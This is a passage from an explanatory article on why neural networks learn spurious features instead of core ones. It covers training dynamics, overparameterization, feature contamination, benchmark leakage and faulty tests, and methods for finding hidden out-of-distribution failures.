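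They greatly affect how long training takes to get there. As the spurious weight, w_s, grows, the pull of each majority example weakens and the pull of each minority example strengthens. The weight stops growing when 0.95 times the pull of a majority example equals 0.05 times the pull of a minority example. Once the margins are large, the pull of an example is about e^(−margin), so the two sides balance when e^(4w_s) = 19, which gives w_s = ln(19)/4, or about 0.74.

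The spurious weight therefore settles near 0.74, not near zero. Its relative importance falls only because the core weight keeps growing, roughly as ln(0.44t), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, training goes as follows.

| Steps | Core weight | Spurious weight | Minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | Wrong |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Wrong |
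| About 220 | 1.9 | 0.9 | Only just right |
| 36,000 | 7.4 | 0.74 | Right |
| 57 million | 14.7 | 0.74 | Right |

After 36,000 steps, the spurious weight is a tenth of the core weight. The classifier classifies all four kinds of example correctly, but a misleading spurious feature larger than 10 would still reverse its prediction. Halving this ratio of weights again takes about 1,600 times as long.

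Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the influence of the spurious feature shrinks no faster than 1/ln t on any task this easy, and that a stronger correlation makes it shrink more slowly. They call the cause statistical skew because it comes from unequal numbers of majority and minority examples.

To isolate the effect in neural networks, they made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it was ten times as large. Duplicates add no information and do not change the maximum-margin solution. Even so, networks trained on the enlarged set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

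### Geometric skew

Sometimes the maximum-margin solution itself uses the spurious feature, so longer training cannot remove the model's reliance on it. This can happen when some examples are harder than others. Suppose that four training examples have a core feature of only 0.2y, perhaps because the bird is partly hidden, though the sign is still right. If 95% of examples are in the majority, there is an 81% chance (0.95⁴) that all four hard examples are too.

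If they are, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1 uses both features. This vector points in the same direction as the maximum-margin classifier. Using only the core feature would require w_c = 5 to reach that margin on the hard examples, while using both requires only w_c = 1.67 and w_s = 0.33, a vector of length 1.7. Training therefore approaches a classifier that relies on the spurious feature. That classifier gets every training example right but misclassifies a hard example with a misleading background, where the margin is 0.2 × 1.67 − 2 × 0.33 = −0.33.

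Nagarajan and colleagues found the same pattern in images of handwritten digits, where separating more training examples using core features alone required a longer weight vector. They suspect this is because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. Separating a small minority therefore takes a shorter vector than separating the full dataset. Let r be the length for the minority divided by the length for the full dataset. For a spurious feature of size 1, they prove that the maximum-margin classifier gives it a weight between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. The weight is close to zero when r is close to 1, but at least about 1 when the minority is tiny and r is close to zero. With a weight that large, reversing the feature can cancel the whole margin.

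They call this cause geometric skew. They show that in linear models on tasks this easy, the spurious feature does harm only if at least one of the two skews is present. More realistic tasks have other causes of failure, such as a core feature too noisy to determine the label on its own.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

In the worked example, both features allow equally simple rules. Often, though, the spurious feature allows a simpler rule than the reliable one. Gradient-based training tends to find simple functions before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias. According to Wilson, a preference for simple solutions is one reason large networks predict well on ID data. The same preference favours the spurious feature whenever it allows the simpler rule.

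*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly, but some features required more complicated rules than others. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled the values of some of them between examples. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced the AUC to about 0.5, no better than guessing, while shuffling all the more complicated features left it at 1.00. The networks had learned nothing usable from the more complicated features, and this held across several architectures.

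It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature, which is why earlier studies relied on partly artificial images such as coloured digits. Without an independent measure of simplicity, the explanation can become circular, because researchers can label whichever feature the network uses as the simple one. Simplicity bias can also cause harm when there is no shortcut to learn. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a model can serve one group worse than another, even when the data are balanced, because that group's examples are more complex for the model.

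Gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), helps to explain why the slower feature may never catch up. Learning one feature leaves little gradient for learning another. In the worked example, the pull of a majority example falls from 0.5 to about 0.04 within 100 steps, mostly because of the spurious feature. By then the core weight has reached 1.2, but it would have reached 2.2 without the spurious feature.

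The minority examples keep shifting the weights toward the core feature, so starvation only delays learning it in this example. If the spurious feature always agreed with the label, there would be no minority examples, and the spurious weight would stay at exactly twice the core weight however long training continued.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows a similar effect with points in a plane and a network of 500 hidden units. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the two classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly lets a straight line separate the classes, and the network then learns to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

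### Why larger models can do worse on minorities

A common remedy for statistical skew is to give minority examples more weight in the training loss. In the worked example, counting each minority example 19 times makes the two pushes on the spurious weight cancel, so it stays at zero after the first step. Reweighting doesn't fix geometric skew, because the maximum-margin classifier depends on where the examples are, not on how much each one counts. In the version with hard examples, the classifier still uses the spurious feature.

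In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that this remedy works for small models but fails for large ones. They trained models of different sizes on the birds, on photographs of celebrities in which hair colour correlates with gender, and on synthetic data. The loss gave equal total weight to each group, meaning each combination of label and spurious attribute. The table shows test error on the group where it was highest.

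| Data | Best small model | Models that fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Birds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | About 55% |

The larger models had lower average error on all three datasets. Without the extra weight on minorities, worst-group error was poor at every size.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the difference by how many examples the model would have to memorise if it relied on each feature. A small model cannot memorise the minority examples, and because they now count heavily, it has to learn a rule that works for them. A large model can use either feature and memorise the exceptions. But each memorised example adds to the coefficients and so makes the weight vector longer, as the weak directions do in linear regression. Training that favours short weight vectors therefore favours the feature that leaves fewer exceptions.

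In Sagawa and colleagues' synthetic data, 300 of the 3,000 examples belong to the minority. The core features are noisy, and even their average has the wrong sign for about 16% of examples, or 480. The spurious features are almost free of noise, so a model that uses them is wrong only about the 300 minority examples. The model therefore has fewer exceptions to memorise if it uses the spurious features. By this rough count, using the core features would require less memorisation once the minority made up more than about 16% of the data. In their simulations, larger models stopped doing harm when the groups were the same size, and also when the spurious features were replaced with noise.

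By this argument, it should help to discard majority examples until all groups are the same size. In the worked example, keeping a random one in 19 majority examples removes all four hard examples 81% of the time, and the maximum-margin classifier then ignores the spurious feature. Equalising the groups in the celebrity data left only 3.4% of the training examples. A large model trained on those examples had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on the full set. The two models had about the same average error. So extra examples can make a large model worse for the minority if nearly all of them belong to the majority. Sagawa and colleagues caution that larger models have been more robust to some other kinds of shift.

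### A theorem about the order of learning

Most of these proofs concern linear models. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a result for a neural network with one hidden layer. The network is trained in the usual way, by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Each hidden unit, or neuron, is a ReLU, a standard type that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise.

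Every input has d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive-or function (XOR). The third coordinate is the spurious feature and equals the label except in a proportion λ of examples. The remaining coordinates are noise.

Neither of the first two coordinates is any use alone, because each agrees with the label exactly half the time. The third coordinate has an average product with the label of 1 − 2λ, so it moves the weights from the very first step. The theorem divides training into three phases:

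1. In a very short phase, each neuron's spurious weight comes to have the same sign as that neuron's effect on the output.
2. The spurious weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar rate, but from a starting push that is smaller by a factor of about √d.
3. The spurious weights are now large enough to give the majority comfortable margins. Their own growth slows, and the growth of the XOR weights almost stops. This is gradient starvation in a non-linear network.

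At the end of training, accuracy is close to 100% on the majority and close to 0% on the minority. By then the network has trained on at least as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the third coordinate were pure noise.

The proof requires the minority to be vanishingly small, with λ falling faster than 1/ln d as the number of coordinates, d, grows. It also assumes fresh examples at every step, small initial weights and very large batches. Batches must be larger than (ln d)⁶ × d, which is about 950,000 examples for 100 coordinates. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same phases in simulations with batches of 5,000, so the pattern probably does not depend on the strict conditions.

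Only the last phase requires the minority fraction λ to shrink toward zero. If λ stays fixed, the spurious weights stop growing once the typical margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is ln 19 for a 5% minority, as in the worked example. The minority examples continue to contribute to the gradient, so the network may still learn XOR. In simulations with a large enough minority, it learned XOR with one group of neurons and used another for the spurious feature, which it never fully unlearned.

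The only analysis of this case so far is a simplified calculation for a single neuron. If the neuron's XOR weight starts at 0.01, that weight overtakes the spurious weight after about 18 units of time (steps times the learning rate) with a 5% minority, and after about 400 with a 0.1% minority. Stopping training early can therefore leave a network with only the spurious feature, even when longer training would have produced both features.

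### Where the shortcut sits in a network

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for the two features in deeper networks. They divided each of four image classifiers into six successive blocks of layers. They trained some blocks on data with a spurious correlation and the others on clean data, in parallel, so that every block could adapt to its neighbours, and measured errors on clean test images.

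This design separates two effects of correlated data on the early blocks. If the early blocks learn from clean data and the later blocks from correlated data, any improvement over a network trained only on correlated data shows how much that network's early blocks had encoded the spurious feature. Swapping the two datasets shows how much of the core feature the early blocks lose when they learn from correlated data, measured by any errors beyond those of a network trained only on clean data.

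No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. In general, earlier blocks encoded the spurious feature and later ones lost the core feature, but the exact blocks varied. When the spurious feature was a small digit stamped in the corner of an image, one network did about 80% of the encoding in the second and third blocks. When it was gender, which was correlated with hair colour, all four networks did about 60% of the encoding in the fifth block. This difference seems reasonable, since recognising gender takes more processing than recognising a digit.

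The loss of the core feature was much more concentrated, with the final layer accounting for 67% to 88% of it when the correlation held in nearly all training images. A final layer trained on clean data therefore removes most of the extra errors, even if every earlier layer learned from correlated data. For one network on the bird images, the spurious correlation raised the error from 2.1% to 18.2%, and training the final layer on clean data would reduce it to about 7%.

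Much of the information about the core feature reaches the final layer, which gives it too little weight, so it is a little misleading to say that deep layers "forget" the feature. Some repair methods depend on this information being present and retrain only the final layer. In the XOR simulations, too, both features survived in different neurons.

### Predicting which feature wins

If features compete, we should be able to measure the strength of each one and predict which one a model will use. One informal, unreviewed experiment tried this with 37 properties of text, such as whether a passage is in Spanish or English and whether it contains computer code. For each pair of properties, a small language model learned to separate two classes that differed in both, for example Spanish code and English prose. Testing the model on the other combinations, Spanish prose and English code, showed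 which property it had learned to use.

Giving each property a single rating, as in chess, predicted most of the results. Ratings fitted to all pairs but one correctly predicted which property would win in the remaining pair in 92% of cases when the whole model was trained, and in 96% when only a linear classifier was trained on the model's internal activations. Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest properties, and whether a passage was true was among the weakest.

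A linear classifier favours the property that shifts the activations further. Suppose one property shifts them by a vector u and the other by v. The line joining the two training classes then runs along u + v. A test passage with the first property but not the second differs from the midpoint in the direction u − v, so its score is proportional to (u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|². In the worked example, the spurious feature has size 2 and the reliable one has size 1. The sizes are again squared, which gives 4 − 1 = 3 in favour of the spurious feature.

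When the whole model was trained, the size of the shift predicted the winner less well, and the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately. The winner also changed for some pairs when the correlation was reversed, which a single rating cannot explain. AI systems did most of the work, and the researcher in charge thinks it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions is wrong. Still, the results suggest that the winner is often predictable before training, at least when the two properties coincide perfectly in the training data.

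### Failure without a spurious correlation

All these explanations depend on a feature that correlates with the label in the training data. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks can also fail because of features without this correlation, and that this may explain much of the OOD failure that researchers attribute to shortcuts.

Suppose that a background feature has an average value of 0.5, whatever the label. In a linear model, the positive examples push its weight up and the negative examples push it down by the same amount, so the weight stays near zero. A ReLU neuron is different because an example can change its incoming weights only if the neuron is active on that example. During training, neurons become active mainly for one class. If a neuron is active on all the positive examples and a tenth of the negative ones, the average push on its background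 weight is roughly

0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.225.

Neurons that respond to the negative class acquire a positive background weight in the same way. A simple network might have one neuron for each class, with a weight of 1 on its own class's core feature and 1 on the background. When the background is 0.5, a positive example gives its neuron an input of 1.5 and leaves the other neuron inactive, so the network answers correctly. If the background changes to −1, the first neuron's input falls to zero. Both neurons are then inactive and the network cannot tell the classes apart, although the core feature hasn't changed.

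Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens in a two-layer ReLU network with many core and background features, but not in a linear network. In the ReLU network, training loss approaches zero, but loss stays high when the background features change sign. The loss also penalises correct answers given with too little confidence, so a high loss does not necessarily mean wrong answers.

Their main evidence from real images comes from networks trained to reproduce the internal representations of large pretrained models such as CLIP, which handle many distribution shifts well. The copies did about as well as the originals on ID data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this shortfall, because any such correlations in the original's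 representations should harm the original and the copy alike.

This argument is not conclusive. The copy is trained only on the ID images, where the background may correlate with parts of the representation that it has to reproduce. If most dogs are on grass, the copy can use grass to predict the part of the representation that stands for dogs. The copy would then have learned a shortcut that the original may not use.

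The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which an experiment could check.

| Experiment | If a spurious correlation is the cause | If contamination is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Make the feature independent of the label in training, then move it outside its usual range | Little harm | Harm |
| Keep familiar values of the feature but pair them with different labels | Harm where the feature misleads | Little harm |
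| Train a linear classifier on the same inputs | It can fail too | It does not fail |
| Examine the errors | They favour the label that the feature suggests | Responses are weak for every class |

The bird results fit a spurious correlation, since the backgrounds are familiar and the errors are concentrated in images with misleading backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues' results on synthetic data also fit this explanation, since balancing the groups was enough to stop increases in model size from hurting performance. Contamination is more plausible for changes that alter every image in the same way, such as a new camera or drawing style.

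An experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues shows how hard such cases are to classify. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs so that most were bluish and a few greenish, with no correlation between tint and label. When all the test images were greenish, accuracy fell by at least about 20 percentage points. They traced this drop, which looks like contamination, to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

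In another experiment, they added a line to every training image regardless of its label and made the line brighter in the test images. Performance fell by at least about 27 points. They attribute the drop to the line overlapping with the rest of the image in the pixel values, which could also affect a linear classifier. Contamination would also cause the drop, but only in a non-linear network, so training a linear classifier on the same images would help to decide between the two explanations.

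## Does a good test score rule out overfitting and spurious features?

A high score on new examples is good evidence against overfitting, provided those examples weren't used in building the model. It is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't rely on a spurious feature, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector showed. Tests on data from other sources should reveal whether it does, but they can also mislead.

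### Reusing a test set

Suppose a test set has n examples, and developers fix k models before they see any scores. With 95% probability, all k test accuracies lie within

√(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n)

of the models' true accuracies. For 10,000 examples, this is 1.4 percentage points for one model and only 2.3 points for a thousand, so testing many models does little harm in itself.

The bound no longer applies when earlier scores influence later models. Researchers call the resulting error adaptive overfitting. In an extreme case, someone submits 1,000 lists of coin-flip answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The best list will score about 51.6%. They then reverse every list that scored below 50%, which raises the average score to about 50.4%, and answer each question by majority vote of the lists. The right answer leads by 8 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 32, so it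 wins 60% of the time. The vote therefore scores 60% on this test and 50% on any other, even though the person saw only the scores and never the correct answers.

Researchers who compete on one benchmark for years keep the ideas that raise the score. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this had led to overfitting to the test set. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

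Despite these large drops, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point that a model had gained on the old test came with more than a point on the new one. Adaptive overfitting should make gains on the new test smaller than those on the old one, since the latest models had benefited most from years of tuning to the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. They found that small changes in how images were selected could shift accuracy by about as much as the drop.

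### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from text collected across the internet, which may include the questions they are later tested on. Developers call this contamination (unrelated to the feature contamination described earlier). A score on leaked questions partly measures performance on training data, and a model that has memorised the answers can do well without being able to solve similar problems.

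Testing models on new questions of the same kind can reveal leakage. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this with GSM1k, a new set of problems modelled on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Some families of models scored up to about 8 points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time scored only slightly lower. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old questions word for word also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation caused part of the drop.

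A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some problems had leaked into training data and that some had faulty tests.

To look for leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) over 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identifier. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for this. These results show that the models had seen some of the problems,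 but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

An audit found the faulty tests among 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, most often tests that reject correct solutions. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. An otherwise correct solution that uses another name will fail.

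Faulty tests of this kind lower scores and leakage raises them, but the two errors don't simply cancel. The audited faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. If all the other problems are sound, a model with no leaked knowledge and no lucky guesses would reach at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Near this ceiling, a model can gain a lot from remembering an arbitrary function name, so higher scores may reflect exposure to the test more than programming ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled which software version had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the description did not.

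OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found much less leakage. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check identified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and a separate panel of engineers identified 249.

The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks, so even by the lower count of broken tasks, at least 7.7% of all tasks must have been both broken and passed. This can happen because some tests accepted incomplete fixes, while others required details that a model might guess. Keeping a test private would prevent leakage but would not repair tasks like these.

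### Accuracy on the line

Even a new test set with no faults can contain the same spurious features as the training data, so researchers also test models on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. When they compare many models, those with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) called this pattern "accuracy on the line."

The line usually appears after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2, and so spreads out the scores near 100%. Accuracy is on the line if

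Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy)

for every model, where Φ⁻¹ is the transformation and a is a positive constant.

Many researchers took this pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. If some models rely on a spurious feature more than others, those models should score higher on ID data and lower on OOD data, so the line should slope downwards. Tanaka and colleagues' two models differ in this way: the one that did better on ordinary problems did worse on stretched ones.

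But models can produce a rising line while relying heavily on shortcuts. The line depends on differences between models, so it can't reveal a shortcut that all of them use equally. The benchmark may also lack a harmful shift, because a spurious feature that still predicts the answer at the new hospital will help there too. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks have this defect. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that a more diverse selection of models shows other patterns on some real datasets.

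Averaging is another possible cause. Suppose the background is misleading in 30% of OOD images. A weaker model classifies 50% of those images correctly and 80% of the others, while a stronger model classifies 40% and 90% correctly. The stronger model still has higher overall OOD accuracy, at 75% compared with 71%.

### Searching for the hidden failures

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in existing benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained 710 to 4,200 models on the same ID data, varying the architecture, initial weights and training settings. They then recorded which OOD examples each model classified correctly.

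Their method, OODSelect, chooses a subset of a given size S from the OOD examples. It gives each example a weight s between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σs)².

The first part looks for examples on which better ID models do worse, and the second keeps the total weight close to S. The method needs no information about what the examples have in common.

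The table gives the largest subset for which Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.3 or lower. They use Pearson correlation, which measures how close the models lie to a straight line. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

| OOD data | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
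|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Photographs from another collection | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlation doesn't change their conclusions. This is true for the X-rays and the comments, but the correlation changes sign for the slides from hospital 5 and the sketches. In those two cases, the negative correlation probably depends on a minority of unusual models.

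### Could the search create the pattern?

A method that searches for negative correlations will find some by chance. Even if every X-ray were unrelated to ID accuracy, about half of the 71,433 images would correlate negatively with it in any finite set of models. Combining those images would produce a strong negative correlation, much as the best of 1,000 noise features seems to predict a label.

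To guard against chance patterns, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with 60% of the models, tuned the method with another 20%, and reported correlations for the remaining 20%, where a chance pattern would disappear because those models played no part in the search. They also repeated the X-ray analysis with entirely different architecture families in the search and the final test. The correlation's strength changed, but the conclusion held. Random subsets of any reasonable size kept the positive correlation. Chance therefore doesn't explain the main results.

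These checks use new models on the same examples. OODSelect produces a list of images without a rule for deciding which new patients belong to the group. A stricter check would describe the group using half of the OOD examples and test the description on the other half. Salaudeen and colleagues took a step towards this by comparing the X-ray subset with the full set. Among other differences, the label "Pleural Other" applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. For the photographs, they asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images. One suggested description was "x-ray or radiographic", although the photographs showed birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. They acknowledge that this approach doesn't give reliable results.

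Mislabelled examples are another possible explanation. If an image of a healthy chest has the label "finding", better models are more likely to classify it correctly and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues address this by selecting the examples that most models misclassify. The correlation on those examples is mostly near zero, so they conclude that their subsets are not just difficult or mislabelled.

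This control has two weaknesses. First, when nearly every model gets an example wrong, accuracy hardly varies between models, so it cannot correlate strongly with anything. With larger selections of difficult X-rays, the correlation turns negative and reaches −0.44. Second, a mislabelled image may not be among those misclassified most often. In a task with two classes, weak models might match the wrong label 40% of the time and strong models 20%, which would be enough to make the correlation negative.

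Another of their results is better evidence against mislabelling. They tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them on the benchmark. On the selected subsets, these models' accuracy correlated positively with their ID accuracy, at 0.62 or higher on every dataset tested. Wrong labels should lower the scores of good models of any kind, so the reversal seems to depend on training on the particular ID data. The vision-language models may have been too weak on medical images for the comparison to mean much there.

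The sizes of the subsets are also easy to misread, because a subset on which average accuracy falls can consist mostly of examples on which it rises. Suppose that from the weakest model to the strongest, accuracy falls by 10 points on 20% of the examples, rises by 3 points on 50% and rises by 30 points on the remaining 30%. The first two groups together make up 70% of the examples, and their average accuracy falls by 0.7 points. If the fall is steady from model to model, the correlation for this subset will be close to −1, even though accuracy falls on only 20% of all the examples. Any search for the largest negative subset will add mildly positive examples until they cancel the negative ones. So the 77% for X-rays does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of the patients.

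The experiment shows that an overall positive correlation can hide groups of examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. It doesn't measure how common harmful spurious correlations are, or show that a spurious feature causes each reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of averaging, but in the conference abstract they write only that it "can be", which fits the evidence better.

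### When one OOD test disagrees with another

Developers often report a single OOD test as evidence that a model is robust in general. If robustness were a single ability, models that did well on one OOD test should do well on others, even when we compare models with equal ID accuracy. The usual way to check this is a partial correlation. For OOD tests A and B and ID accuracy I, it is

(r_AB − r_AI · r_BI) / √((1 − r_AI²)(1 − r_BI²)),

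where r_AB is the ordinary correlation between A and B, and so on. If A and B correlate 0.8 with each other and 0.9 with ID accuracy, the partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05. The two tests seem to agree well, but ID accuracy accounts for all of the agreement.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2026) applied this to two families of language models, OLMo2 and OPT, measuring performance on several OOD tests at successive points during fine-tuning. Whether the partial correlation between two tests was positive or negative depended strongly on the model. The individual correlations are probably imprecise, because successive versions of one model are not independent and little variation may remain once ID performance is held constant. Still, the result does not support using one OOD test in place of the rest.

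A comparison of two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, supports the same conclusion. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained both to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words, where a model that treats shared words as proof that one sentence follows from the other will often be wrong. BERT scored about 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and RoBERTa scored 74%. When they trained both models to detect toxic comments, RoBERTa had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT, 56% compared with 59%. So RoBERTa was more robust to one spurious feature and slightly less robust to another.

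The ranking of methods for removing shortcuts also differed between tasks. The method that helped BERT most on HANS raised its score by 12.6 points, but was among the weakest on toxic comments. Retraining only the final layer worked best on toxic comments but did not help on the sentence pairs.

### Testing a suspected feature

No single out-of-distribution test covers every spurious feature, so a useful test has to target particular ones. Testing on examples the developers have never used reveals memorisation and adaptive overfitting. Detecting a shortcut also requires data with a known shift, where the suspected feature no longer goes with the label in the usual way. Geirhos and colleagues created such a shift by moving the stars and moons to different corners.

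When moving the feature is impractical, developers can report results separately for groups where it helps and groups where it misleads. BERT's average accuracy on the toxic comments was 92.6%, but its accuracy was only 59% on the worst of 16 combinations of label and demographic group.

When groups are small, though, the lowest measured accuracy tends to understate the true worst-group accuracy. If 16 groups each have 100 test examples and a true accuracy of 80%, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest of the 16 will be about 73% on average. Retesting the lowest-scoring group on new examples removes this bias.

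A group may be difficult for reasons other than the suspected feature, so group results don't establish what the model is responding to. A more direct test is to edit that feature without changing the correct answer and see whether the prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava automated this test in UNMASK, which works as follows for the sentence pairs.

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
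2. A program measures how strongly each pattern goes with each label in one part of the data, then repeats the test on another part. Patterns that fail to replicate are discarded, which removes most chance patterns.
3. The program looks at examples where the pattern is present but the usual label is wrong. If the classifier predicts the usual label there more often than it does without the pattern, the pattern goes forward.
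4. A language model makes a small edit that removes the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The classifier relies on the pattern if the edit significantly lowers the probability it gives to the usual label, by more than a small threshold.

The first two steps find correlations in the data, and the last two test whether a particular classifier uses them. The procedure selected ten patterns in the sentence pairs, including the well-known ones, shared words and negation. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of these, but confirmed only six for RoBERTa, although both were trained on the same data.

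The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no" (an odds ratio of 10). The word "never" alone had an odds ratio of only 2.9. Yet the test did not show that either classifier relied on the stronger pattern, so a strong correlation in the training data is not enough to show that a model has learned a shortcut.

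Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the procedure on film reviews, where the patterns it found were mostly opinion words. The classifier is supposed to detect such words, so they should not count as shortcuts. None of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect, and the average change in probability was below one percentage point. This is reassuring, though it comes from a single training run on each of two datasets. The result also depends on the edit, because replacing "wonderful" with a synonym should not change the prediction even in a classifier that relies heavily on opinion words.

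The edits are the weakest part of the method. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, six had changed the correct answer, and in such cases a changed prediction doesn't indicate a shortcut. An edit can also alter other properties of a sentence, such as its length. When several patterns occur together, the procedure usually removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge these last two problems, and also that the method only finds patterns that a short piece of code can express. It would miss a shortcut based on topic or writing style.

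## What does it mean for a model to learn a relation instead of surface features?

A relation, such as "same as" or "larger than", can hold between two or more items, whatever they are. A surface feature, such as colour or position in an image, belongs to an individual item. If the correct answer depends only on a relation, the same rule still works when every item is replaced with an unfamiliar one, even though the surface features change. This is why people expect a model that has learned the relation to cope better with unfamiliar data.

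### Same or different

In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) studied the simplest case by training networks to decide whether two vectors, or "symbols", were identical. All the training pairs came from a small set of random symbols, and every test pair used new ones. A network that compared the two symbols would get the test pairs right, but one that had memorised its training pairs could only guess.

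A network with four hidden units is enough. Let s and s′ be the sums of the entries in the two vectors. The network computes

|s + s′| − ρ|s − s′|

and answers "same" if the result is positive. For identical vectors the second term vanishes, so the answer is always right. For different random vectors it is right with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50% when ρ = 1 and 94% when ρ = 10. The rule doesn't refer to any particular symbol, so it works as well for new symbols as for old ones.

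Training finds a rule of this kind if it changes the hidden units substantially. Tong and Pehlevan call this rich learning. Their approximate formula gives 91% accuracy on new symbols after training on three symbols and 97% after five, regardless of how many entries the vectors have. In lazy learning, the hidden units barely change, and the network has to rely on statistical side effects. For example, the sum of the entries in a pair has twice the variance when the two vectors are identical. Lazy networks can also learn the task, but the number of training symbols they need may grow with the square of the number of entries in each vector.

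The same pattern appeared with images of random dots and of geometric shapes. When networks had to decide whether two photographs showed the same kind of thing, the richest network did worst, perhaps because it overfitted. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) notes that early image networks had difficulty with the same-different task, but that this doesn't mean neural networks can't represent the relation.

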